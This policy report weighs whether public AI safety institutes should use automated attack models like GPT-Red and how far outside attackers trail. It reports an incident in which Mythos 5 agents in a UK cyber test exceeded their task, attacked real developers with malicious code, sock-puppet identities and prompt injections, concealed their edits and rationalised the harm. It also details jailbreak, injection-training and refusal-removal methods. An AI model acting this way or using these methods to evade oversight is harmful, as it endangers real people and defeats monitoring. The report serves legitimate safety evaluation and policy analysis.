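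This result partly weakens the case for giving the institute GPT-Red, since its staff found serious weaknesses with their own methods. But that took experts, repeated rounds and close cooperation from OpenAI, and the institute couldn't do the same for a hundred small developers. A strong attack model would probably help the institute more by letting it test other models than by improving its tests of GPT-5.6.

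The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, also has voluntary agreements with laboratories. Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million in 2024, less than a tenth of what Britain had provided. In January 2025, its staff described prompt injection attacks they had developed with British colleagues against an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best existing attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases, and the best new one in 81%. A small public team can therefore improve greatly on published attacks, at least against a model that predates the recent hardening.

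The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. From August 2026, the Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it. The Commission can demand access, including to source code, and fine a developer that refuses. The office had about 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers and economists, and it buys much of its technical help. That year the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of work on evaluating AI risks. The Commission could hire a company that has a good automated attacker, but it hasn't announced one of its own.

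### Three ways to get an attacker

An institute could train its own attacker from scratch, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red. OpenAI hasn't said what GPT-Red cost, but its search for universal jailbreaks, which took over 700,000 chip-hours, gives a sense of scale. At $2 per A100 chip-hour, that search would cost about $1.4 million. Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer, has 5,448 chips, each roughly three times as fast as an A100, so the whole machine could run the same search in under two days.

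Training GPT-Red probably took far more computing than the search. If it took a hundred times as much, which is a guess, the training would cost about $140 million, more than Britain gave the institute's forerunner for all its work, and would occupy Isambard-AI for about six months. The institute might be able to afford a run a tenth of that size once, but it would have to repeat the training as models improved, and other researchers also need the supercomputer.

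Even with funding, an institute would have no model as good as GPT-5.5 to start from, and it would lack OpenAI's large stock of training tasks and defenders.

Borrowing a laboratory's attacker would be much cheaper. The laboratory could keep the attacker on its own computers and let the institute's staff choose the targets and goals. The institute already relies on a laboratory's model in a similar way. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the institute used Claude Opus 5 to run simulated tests of eight models, including Opus 5.

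An attack model borrowed from a laboratory is a poor test of that laboratory's own models, because the laboratory has trained them to resist it. OpenAI's GPT-Red would be a better test of a start-up's model, which has never been trained against it. However, OpenAI might then learn which competitors were being tested and how their models failed, and it could withdraw access after an unwelcome result.

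The remaining route is to adapt an open-weight model. The institute would download one, train it to stop refusing, and connect it to a tool that lets it revise attacks as GPT-Red does. The institute would need nobody's permission, and it could keep the same attacker for years to compare new models with old ones. But the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, so the attacker would probably be weaker than GPT-Red.

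The last two routes work well together. An institute could use its own adapted model to test the lender's systems and the borrowed attacker to test every other developer's. The two attackers together would probably cost far less than a training run on GPT-Red's scale.

### How a test reached a real software project

All three routes involve running a capable model with few restrictions. In July 2026, AISI lost control of a test that did this. The models' task was to break into a computer network, so they weren't attack models in this report's sense, but one of them ended up attacking people and other AI systems.

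The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent practises hacking. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, including 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. A typical task was to find a protected piece of data. The agents worked on isolated virtual machines, but the institute had left their internet access open so that they could download tools, and had not told them to leave the rest of the internet alone. It had also switched off the developers' hacking filters to measure the models' full abilities.

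Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs went beyond the ranges and acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by Sol.

In the worst run, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, submitted the code and created several fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless and considered starting again under another name. It also sent people files and messages meant to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code.

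Some of these messages contained prompt injections. Without instructions, Mythos 5 had therefore begun to do what OpenAI trained GPT-Red to do. One agent also left public notes offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. On 28 July, the institute's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and the agent's operators started reviewing its activity within minutes. The institute ended every run within an hour of the alert. It has found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

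The agents were trying to complete a hard task, and in some runs the institute made it harder by giving instructions that wrongly implied no solution existed within the permitted limits. This mistake doesn't fully explain the attacks, since some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed. The institute also had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute then scanned about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour.

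### The replays

The institute and Anthropic investigated the incident separately and shared their findings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the agent's actions affected real people or organisations in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs. The company called the agent's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

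In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", so it might have mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. To test this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the run with a simulated internet (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

An agent on a long task periodically summarizes its work because it can't keep the whole record in working memory. The researchers took a summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and added statements that the maintainer was a real person, had nothing to do with the test, and was on the real internet. They then either let the agent continue for up to 50 steps or asked it whether an attack would be harmful and out of bounds.

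After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and break the rules. But it still attacked when it resumed the task, and did so in every sample even after 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 samples. Five of the six other models in this experiment also often attacked in situations where they had said an attack would do harm. The result depended somewhat on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch between what models said and what they did in just three models.

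Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but a human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, and every one they found supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too heavily, though they don't know enough about Anthropic's training to be sure.

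In a larger experiment, the researchers built 100 simulated hacking challenges and gave eight models the chance to attack someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
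| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column suggests that GPT-5.5 might have attacked more often if attacking had been easier, though it looks safe in the middle column. In one run, for example, Mythos 5 reasoned that it had no way to get an email or GitHub account.

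The simulation makes some of these figures hard to interpret. In 89% of runs, Astra's reasoning described its tools' responses as fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet. Anthropic's newer models attacked less than Mythos 5 but also suspected more often that they were taking an alignment test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or this suspicion explains the drop in attacks. The evidence about Mythos 5 is firmer because its reasoning raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs and it had attacked real people in July.

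### Running an attack model safely

An institute with an attack model could avoid most of what went wrong in July. GPT-Red can do its usual work on a simulated inbox with no internet connection, and staff could install the tools it needs beforehand. AISI now requires a specific justification before an agent gets internet access. It is also adding checks that the intended solution works and monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test.

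It may be harder to stop an attack model than other models from treating a real target as practice. Mythos 5 produced justifications for doing this even though nobody had trained it specifically to attack other models. GPT-Red was trained entirely on simulated targets and rewarded for beating them, so it might be at least as likely to treat a real inbox as an exercise, although nobody has published a test of this. Instructions are therefore a weak safeguard, and the computers that run the attacker should have no way to reach a real inbox.

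Monitoring the attacker's reasoning may not be enough either. Järviniemi and colleagues note that motivated reasoning can mislead a monitor, because an attacker that describes every victim as simulated leaves a record that looks like one from a legitimate test. A monitor should therefore also check where each message is going.

Companies have had incidents too, so this one doesn't show that public institutes are worse at this. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face happened the same month. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests built by one outside partner. The partner had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic found three of these cases by scanning about 141,000 records, and missed the fourth in its first search.

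AISI compares well on openness. A week after the first alert, it published an account of the incident that included its own mistakes, and it is giving the records to the evaluation group METR for independent review. But security clearances and public ownership didn't prevent the incident, so a laboratory could reasonably ask for proof of the new controls before lending the institute an attack model.

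### Theft

A thief would have good reason to target an institute that held several laboratories' attackers. An experiment that AISI reported in April 2026 suggests how much a model can learn from inside a test environment. The institute ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The agent stole nothing, but an intruder would find the same information useful.

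Governments can draw on experts that few companies could hire. AISI, for example, works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on defending their systems. Borrowing an attack model also reduces the risk, because the weights never leave the laboratory. The institute would still hold login details that a thief could use. Hurel and colleagues list stolen credentials and access that outlasts the test among their main categories of risk. The institute could limit both by giving each tester a short-lived login that works only from the institute's machines.

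### Offensive use by governments

A government could use an institute's attack model to spy. The model could write prompt injections, and a good one might get a foreign minister's email assistant to forward confidential messages. Governments also keep defensive and offensive work close together. The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which takes part in offensive operations. In 2025, the US government refocused CAISI on national security, including the search for vulnerabilities in adversaries' AI systems. An attack used to show that a foreign model is unsafe would also let an intelligence agency exploit that model.

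Governments have kept software flaws secret so that they could exploit them. The US National Security Agency used a flaw in Windows for years without telling Microsoft. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for exploiting it, and a month later criminals used the tool to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations hadn't installed it. If a government kept prompt injections secret in the same way, it would leave its own citizens' AI assistants vulnerable too.

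One reply is that a large intelligence agency doesn't need an institute's attacker, because it can pay to develop its own. Governments already buy secret software flaws. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would have to bid against Russia and North Korea. This reply is fairly convincing for the United States or China, but less so for a small country that could never train a strong attacker and might get one through its institute.

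The law could also require the institute to report every working attack to the developer within a fixed time, and bar it from giving other agencies the attacker or any unreported attack. An outside inspector could check the institute's logs. If a laboratory hosted the attacker, it would have its own record of how the government used the model, although a determined government might force the laboratory to cooperate. These rules would reduce the danger, but foreign developers would still have to trust a state to obey its own restrictions in secret. The links with intelligence agencies that help an institute judge weapons instructions also make the institute harder to trust.

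### Goodwill and legal powers

AISI's agreements are voluntary, so a company that disliked its findings could give it less time or less access the next year. Borrowing an attacker from that company would make AISI more dependent on it, because the company could then withdraw both the model under test and the tool for testing it. AISI can avoid losing the tool by adapting an open-weight attacker, but only a legal right of access, such as the EU's, prevents a company from restricting access to the model.

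Legal powers could also make companies less cooperative. OpenAI gave the British testers the wording of its policies and its monitor's reasoning because it wanted their help. A company under legal compulsion might provide only what the law requires and send a lawyer to every meeting. After the July incident, the institute and Anthropic agreed on terms that let a few researchers on each side study the unredacted records. An adversarial relationship might have slowed that process.

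Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should test models during training, since a misaligned model can do harm before its release. The escape of OpenAI's unreleased research model in July supports this. But few companies are likely to let a government attack a half-trained model whenever it likes, and a law requiring this would need to protect their secrets.

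### Foreign developers

A public institute will find it easier to publish embarrassing results about a foreign developer than about a domestic one. In September 2025, CAISI reported that agents running on the most secure DeepSeek model it tested were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on leading American models. The finding was useful to anyone choosing a model for an email assistant. But CAISI's mandate singles out adversaries' systems, so Chinese readers might wonder whether it would have published the same result about an American company.

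The institutes have continued to test Chinese models. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the hacking ability of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and AISI reported that the model trailed the leading closed American models. The institutes can test any open-weight model without the developer's cooperation, but they can't offer Chinese companies the private pre-release tests that American companies receive unless those companies are willing to hand over unreleased models.

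An institute could reduce the unfairness by using the same attacks, number of attempts and reporting delay for every developer. It should also send foreign developers the attacks that worked before publishing the results. This would give Chinese companies free help, which some politicians would dislike, but it would also protect British and American companies that have built products on Chinese models.

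### A single point of failure

When AISI discovered the July incident, it stopped all related tests and cut its staff's access to the most capable models. This was sensible, but if hundreds of small developers had relied on the institute, their tests might have stopped too. A budget cut or a change of government could stop them for longer. Relying on a single public attack model could also leave every developer with the same blind spots, as a shared commercial service could.

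Several institutes with different attackers would be more reliable than one. Britain already has agreements with the American, Australian and German governments, and an international network of institutes ran a joint test of AI agents in 2025. One member could adapt a Chinese open-weight model while another borrowed GPT-Red, and each could test models for the others during an outage. Small countries could share the cost if the members agreed on who could see the attacks and how soon developers had to receive them.

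## How far outsiders trail, and for how long

If an attacker that anyone can build finds nearly as much as GPT-Red, keeping GPT-Red secret protects few people, and small developers and auditors lose little by going without it. The further ahead GPT-Red is, and the longer it stays ahead, the more dangerous releasing it would be and the more these groups lose without it. Nobody has published a test of GPT-Red and a public attacker on the same target, so the evidence is indirect. The broadest evidence comes from a study of ordinary models attacking one another.

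### Attack success and general ability

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The attackers were 22 open-weight models, and the 29 targets also included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. To keep the attackers from refusing, the researchers first retrained each one on about 1,500 harmful examples, which barely changed its general ability.

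They used four jailbreak methods:

- In PAIR, the attacker rewrites its prompt after each answer, over five rounds, and does this five times from scratch.
- In Tree of Attacks with Pruning, it develops the two most promising prompts at each stage.
- In PAP, it tries 25 persuasion strategies once each and learns nothing from the answers.
- In Crescendo, it gets eight turns in each of three separate conversations.

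Each attacker tried to get help with 50 harmful requests from HarmBench. A judge model that played no part in the attacks scored every answer. A request counted as broken if any of up to 25 attempts worked. Each pair's success rate is the share of requests that its best method broke.

Panfilov and colleagues measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers subjects from law to physics. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its exam score. Success against a target fell slowly as the target's score approached the best attacker's, and quickly once the target was ahead.

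For a single target, success follows an S-shaped curve. The researchers convert each exam score *p* into log-odds, *L*(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which spreads out the scores near 0 and 1. The capability gap *δ* is the attacker's log-odds minus the target's, and the predicted success rate is

success = 1 / (1 + e^−(*kδ* + *b*))

The typical target in the study had *k* = 1.73, which sets how steep the curve is, and *b* = −0.79, which sets the success rate between equals at 31%.

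Suppose the target is Qwen2.5-72B, a large open-weight model that scored 0.63, and the attacker is the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 0.40 after its retraining:

1. The attacker's log-odds are ln(0.40 / 0.60) = −0.41, and the target's are ln(0.63 / 0.37) = 0.53.
2. The gap is −0.41 − 0.53 = −0.94.
3. The exponent term *kδ* + *b* is 1.73 × (−0.94) − 0.79 = −2.42.
4. The predicted success rate is 1 / (1 + e^2.42), or about 8%.

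If the retrained Qwen2.5-72B, which scores 0.62, attacks instead, the predicted success rate rises to 30%, or about 15 of the 50 requests, compared with about 4 for the smaller attacker.

The curve held up in two checks. A version fitted to Qwen targets roughly predicted the results for closed reasoning models that the researchers had left out of the fit. When they ran PAIR on 50 requests from another collection, every attacker succeeded more often, but more capable models were still more successful attackers. The slope is therefore more trustworthy than any particular success rate.

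Individual targets can be far from the typical curve. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than expected from their exam scores, probably because of Meta's safety training. GPT-5.6, which trained against GPT-Red, may be another exception, though for injections rather than jailbreaks. The formula is also very sensitive near the top of the exam, so its predictions would be unreliable for models with nearly perfect scores. If attacker and target both score 0.50 and the target gains two points, predicted success falls from 31% to 28%. If both start at 0.90, the same gain lowers it to 23%.

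The study's main limitation here is that it used attackers that were prompted rather than trained, and models from early 2025 or before. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that training might turn a weak model into a much stronger attacker, which their curve would not capture. Such gains are possible, since GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5 and became much better at attacking through training. The study also covered only jailbreaks, whereas GPT-Red specialises in injections.

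The researchers also forecast that human testers will become less effective as models overtake them. The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 suggest that this hadn't fully happened by summer 2026.

### Where GPT-Red's lead comes from

GPT-Red combines a strong starting model, repeated queries to the target and training in attack. OpenAI's replay of the 2025 injection contest helps to separate them:

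| Attacker | What it had | Success against GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human contestants | Their own skill | 13% of scenarios |
| GPT-5.5, one attack | A strong model | About the same as people |
| GPT-5.5 with the query tool | A strong model and repeated queries | Much higher |
| GPT-Red with the query tool | All of this and attack training | 84% of scenarios |

A strong model by itself did no better than the contestants, so nearly all of GPT-Red's lead over people came from querying and training. Outsiders can imitate the querying by renting a commercial model and writing a tool that submits its draft attacks to a copy of the target, so that the model can revise them. However, they can't rent a model that has had the attack training.

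Wallace and colleagues also found that GPT-Red tended to use the query tool more than GPT-5.5 did, so some of its lead came from trying more often. It was still ahead when both made the same number of queries, so the training apparently made it more persistent and improved its individual attacks.

The 84% can't be divided into fixed shares for each ingredient, because GPT-Red learned to attack with the query tool and much of what it learned may be useless without it. OpenAI also hasn't published results from training a weaker model the same way. Those results would be very useful to outsiders, who can copy the published method but can't start from GPT-5.5.

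Part of GPT-Red's lead may also come from greater willingness to attack, if GPT-5.5 held back in OpenAI's comparison as better-aligned models did for Dreadnode. An outsider could cheaply remove such reluctance by retraining an open-weight model, as Panfilov and colleagues did.

Some security experts think good software around a model can make up for a weaker model. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) argues there is "nothing magic about OpenAI's frontier models". It cites Aisle, a Czech company that reproduced the flaw-finding results of Anthropic's Mythos with a smaller, cheaper model and more sophisticated software. Aisle's results concern flaws in ordinary programs, but the large gain GPT-5.5 got from a query tool suggests that something similar holds for injections.

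OpenAI's small data-theft test suggests a limit to this argument, because GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder tasks even though it used the same software as GPT-Red. Good software may be enough for an outsider to find easy weaknesses, while the hard ones require training.

All of these measurements used OpenAI's models as targets. So did a test in which Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on versions of GPT it had not trained against. GPT-Red may have learned to exploit weaknesses that OpenAI's models share. The fake chain of thought, for example, might not work on a model that reasons in a different style. Wallace and colleagues write that the attack works on a wide range of models, but they give no success rates for Claude, Gemini or any open-weight model. GPT-Red's lead could be smaller on those models.

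### Attackers that outsiders have trained

Outsiders don't seem to be far behind in ideas. The fake chain of thought is GPT-Red's best-known invention, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell discovered it independently in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026).

Researchers had also shown before GPT-Red that attackers which adapt to a defence are far more dangerous than fixed lists of attacks. The main study is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025). *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that defences reported to stop nearly all attacks can fail badly, or even completely, against adaptive attackers. One of the study's methods was reinforcement learning, but *PISmith* notes that the details and code for that part are not fully public. Other researchers can therefore learn that the defences fail without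 being able to run the attacker that broke them.

An attacker called RL-Hammer (Wen and colleagues, 2025) also uses reinforcement learning. Two of its seven authors, Yuxin Wen and Chuan Guo, also co-wrote the GPT-Red paper, as did Milad Nasr. Researchers who publish their work therefore have the skills to train an attacker, although a rich laboratory can hire them.

Yin and colleagues, at Pennsylvania State University, built PISmith to solve a problem with training an attacker against strong defences. Almost every early attack fails, so the attacker has little to learn from. The standard training method, GRPO, compares each attack with the average of its group, which might be 15 attacks on one web page with only one success. The attacker learns to imitate its few successes, so its attacks become increasingly similar and it stops finding new ones.

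PISmith changes the training in two ways. It gives the attacker a bonus for variety when its attacks become too similar, and the bonus is larger when few of them succeed. It also gives successful attacks more weight when they are rare. If *r* is the share of attacks that worked and *r* is below one half, the weight is

1 + 4 × (0.5 − *r*) / 0.5

One success in 15 gets a weight of about 4.5. Once half the attacks work, the weight is 1 and training proceeds normally.

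Yin and colleagues tested each change on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a small model that its developers had hardened against prompt injections. With neither change, the trained attacker succeeded in 5% of attempts. The extra weight alone raised this to 9%, and the variety bonus alone raised it to 57%. With both, the attacker succeeded in 87% of attempts, and in practically every scenario when given ten attempts. RL-Hammer succeeded in 48% of attempts and Tree of Attacks with Pruning in 11%.

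PISmith got these results with Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with four billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The model trained on 100 examples, making 15 attacks per example on each of ten passes, or about 15,000 attacks. Yin and colleagues have published the code.

AgentDojo is a harder test, in which an agent handles email, banking and travel bookings. An attack succeeds only if the agent picks the right tool and fills in the right details, such as the attacker's account number. Against GPT-5-nano, OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 model, PISmith succeeded in 38% of scenarios within ten attempts. After Yin and colleagues added a more varied set of public training tasks, it succeeded in 75%. Part of the outsiders' disadvantage may therefore come from a shortage of good training tasks, which is cheaper to fix than a shortage of chips.

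These results are far from showing that PISmith rivals GPT-Red. The commercial models it attacked were small, cheap versions, and Yin and colleagues report no tests on GPT-5.5 or its successors. They also trained PISmith against the target it would attack. OpenAI designed GPT-Red to attack new models without further training. Panfilov and colleagues note that earlier trained attackers often did poorly against newer targets. If an outsider has to train on every new target, the provider of a closed model has thousands of chances to notice the attacks and close the account.

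*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also describes a public version of self-play, which trains a single model to play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful request to disguise it, or makes a harmless one look dangerous. The defender loses if it helps with the harmful request or refuses the harmless one. Each experiment took about two to four hours on four NVIDIA H200 chips, which would cost about $32 to $64 at an assumed rent of $4 per chip-hour.

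Self-play also made the attacks more varied, as it did at OpenAI. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% of the self-play attacker's. Liu and colleagues prove that if the game reached a point where neither side could do better by changing its strategy, the defender would respond safely to every prompt. Their models didn't reach that point. X-Teaming, a separate attack method that uses GPT-4o to plan conversations, still succeeded 62% to 80% of the time against three of the trained defenders, so the self-play attacker had evidently missed many weaknesses.

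| Attacker | Starting model | Reported training | A published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red | GPT-5.5 | About as much computing as a commercial model's reinforcement learning | 84% of contest scenarios against GPT-5.1 |
| PISmith | Qwen3-4B | About 15,000 attacks in the basic version | 75% of AgentDojo scenarios against GPT-5-nano, within ten attempts and with extra training tasks |
| RL-Hammer | Qwen3-4B, in Yin and colleagues' tests | Same examples as PISmith, with a second, undefended target | 96% on InjecAgent, a simpler agent test, against GPT-5-nano within ten attempts |
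| Liu and colleagues' self-play | Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters | 8 to 16 chip-hours | More varied attacks than an attacker trained alone |

The success rates in the table can't be used to rank the attackers, because the targets, tasks and numbers of attempts differ. RL-Hammer's 96%, for example, comes from a test in which the agent makes only one decision. But the table shows how little outsiders have spent so far. Yin and colleagues expect PISmith to improve with a stronger starting model, such as GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4 Pro, but leave that experiment for later. Until somebody tries it, the best public attacker is probably much weaker than one that public methods could produce.

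### Could somebody copy GPT-Red?

OpenAI's researchers doubt that others could easily match their attacker. The Next Web reported that one of them, Chris Choquette-Choo, said training such an attacker from the published idea is not trivial. This is plausible, because compared with Liu and colleagues, OpenAI had a much better starting model, a larger set of realistic tasks, many strong defenders and far more computing power.

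Some of these advantages would last longer than others. Another large laboratory already has its own versions of all four. A university group can collect public tasks and use open-weight models as defenders, but it would have to wait for a good enough starting model and for cheaper computing.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a million attack attempts that cost $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two. A small company could then run a number of attempts that only a large one can afford now.

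However, Epoch AI's estimate covers the cost of using models, and anyone copying an attacker also has to train one. Reinforcement learning consists largely of running models repeatedly, so training an attacker should get cheaper too, though not necessarily at the same rate. The estimate also applies to a fixed level of ability, so it describes how soon outsiders could afford an attacker as good as today's. Meanwhile, the laboratories will be using the same savings to build better ones.

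The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months rather than years. Schneier on Security describes Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 as a rival to the leading American models, though the UK AI Security Institute's assessment of its hacking ability is less favourable. Even by that assessment, an open-weight model as good as GPT-5.5 is probably not far off, and users could remove its refusals and train it to attack.

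A reasonable guess is that a well-funded company could match the GPT-Red of July 2026 within about a year of the paper. Small groups might take one to two years, or less if such a company released its attacker. Catching up would take longer if the main obstacle is a lack of good training tasks, since neither cheaper chips nor better open-weight models supply those. It would take less time if PISmith's method works as well on a large model as on a small one.

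Outsiders who matched the July 2026 attacker would still be behind OpenAI, which was already using newer attackers in September. They could find many weaknesses in old models and in open-weight models that nobody has hardened, but they might find few in the newest closed models, which have trained against stronger attackers. Secrecy about any one attacker therefore probably delays outsiders by a year or two, but they could remain at a disadvantage in testing the newest models for as long as the laboratories keep improving their attackers.

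### A test that would measure the gap

To replace these guesses with a measurement, someone would have to run public and in-house attackers on the same targets with equal budgets. The public attackers should include a large open-weight model with a query tool, and the same model after PISmith's training. The in-house attackers should include GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 with the same tool. Comparing the four would show how much attack training adds to each starting model.

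The targets should come from several developers, and none of the attackers should have trained on them. GPT-5.6 could be an additional target, but the testers would need to report its results separately because it learned to resist GPT-Red specifically. The scenarios should also be new to every attacker. To estimate a success rate near 50% to within five percentage points, the testers would need about 385 scenarios, compared with the ten in OpenAI's data-theft test.

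"Equal budgets" can mean that every attacker gets the same number of queries or the same amount of money. A test with equal queries measures skill, while equal spending lets a cheap open-weight model make many more attempts and is closer to the choice a small developer faces. The testers should report both, and should plot the share of scenarios broken against the number of queries, since one attacker may lead after ten queries and another after a thousand.

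The same judge should score every attempt afterwards, with people checking a sample. Panfilov and colleagues found that the judge an attacker used during its search made little difference when they later scored all 25 attempts, but it mattered when they counted only the attempt that this judge had ranked highest. Scoring every attempt would therefore keep differences between judges from being mistaken for differences between attackers.

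The testers could express the result as a delay by keeping the same targets and testing each new public attacker on them. If a public attacker released in December 2027 matched GPT-Red's July 2026 performance, outsiders would be 17 months behind on those targets.

OpenAI could take part without releasing GPT-Red. A public institute could send OpenAI sealed scenarios, watch GPT-Red run on the company's computers, and replay the final attacks itself. If the targets were open-weight models such as Kimi K3, OpenAI wouldn't need a competitor's permission to attack them. The institute's side of the test would be fairly cheap. Panfilov and colleagues ran the attacks for their 600 pairs on one machine with eight chips and spent $2,000 on access to closed models.

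## What a weaker attacker costs a developer

A developer that can harden its model only against weak attacks may release one that fails against stronger ones. For an open-weight developer, this matters more for prompt injection than for jailbreaks. Anyone who downloads the model can train away its refusals, so hardening it against jailbreaks has limited value. But resistance to prompt injection protects the honest person running the model from third parties, and that person has no reason to remove it.

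### What survives release

Removing a model's refusals is easy. Before OpenAI released its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues gave the larger one extra reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). With mild tuning, the model refused almost none of these requests and kept its general abilities. The researchers had OpenAI's training software, but outsiders also remove refusals, and "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models are already public.

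Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive retraining, so that removing them would take almost as much work as training a new model. Results so far are poor. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests for such safeguards, notes that papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile retraining. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best last several hundred steps. Attempts to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge have tended to hide it instead. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading unlearning methods. Some attacks, such as abliteration, need no retraining and instead edit a model's internals to suppress refusal. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tests safeguards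 against abliteration. Layering two defences worked better than the alternatives, but still did not work well.

Refusals in an open-weight model still have some use. If a bank runs a customer chatbot on one, customers can type messages but can't retrain the model, so resistance to jailbreaks protects the bank from embarrassing or harmful answers. That resistance doesn't stop a criminal who can retrain a copy at home.

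Injection resistance holds up better after release, though publishing the weights also helps attackers, who can practise on an exact copy for as long as necessary with no provider watching. Seeing the parameters seems to help them less than this practice does. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* finds that an injection's meaning and structure matter more than the word-by-word optimisation that access to the parameters allows. Retraining on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's refusals and might also weaken its injection resistance, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents should test it again.

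Many businesses could be affected. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 figures showing that 88% of organisations used AI in at least one business function and 62% were experimenting with agents. These figures combine open-weight and closed models, so they are only an upper limit on open-weight use. But developers are now building open-weight models for this market. The American company Reflection designed its first open-weight model, Beam, for coding and long office tasks, and released it in November 2026 under a licence that allows commercial use.

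### Retraining a model for harm before release

Since anyone can remove an open-weight model's refusals, testing the model as released reveals little about what a determined criminal could do with it. The developer needs to retrain the model to be harmful and then measure how dangerous it is. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss and calls the method malicious fine-tuning.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues imagined an adversary with technical skill, good training software and a budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars for computing. This adversary couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of further training. The researchers played the part in two fields:

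- In biology, they trained the model to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions. They also had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into laboratory protocols, and trained gpt-oss to find them.
- In hacking, they trained it on 264 challenges from security competitions, with a terminal and a browser. They blocked websites that contained the solutions.

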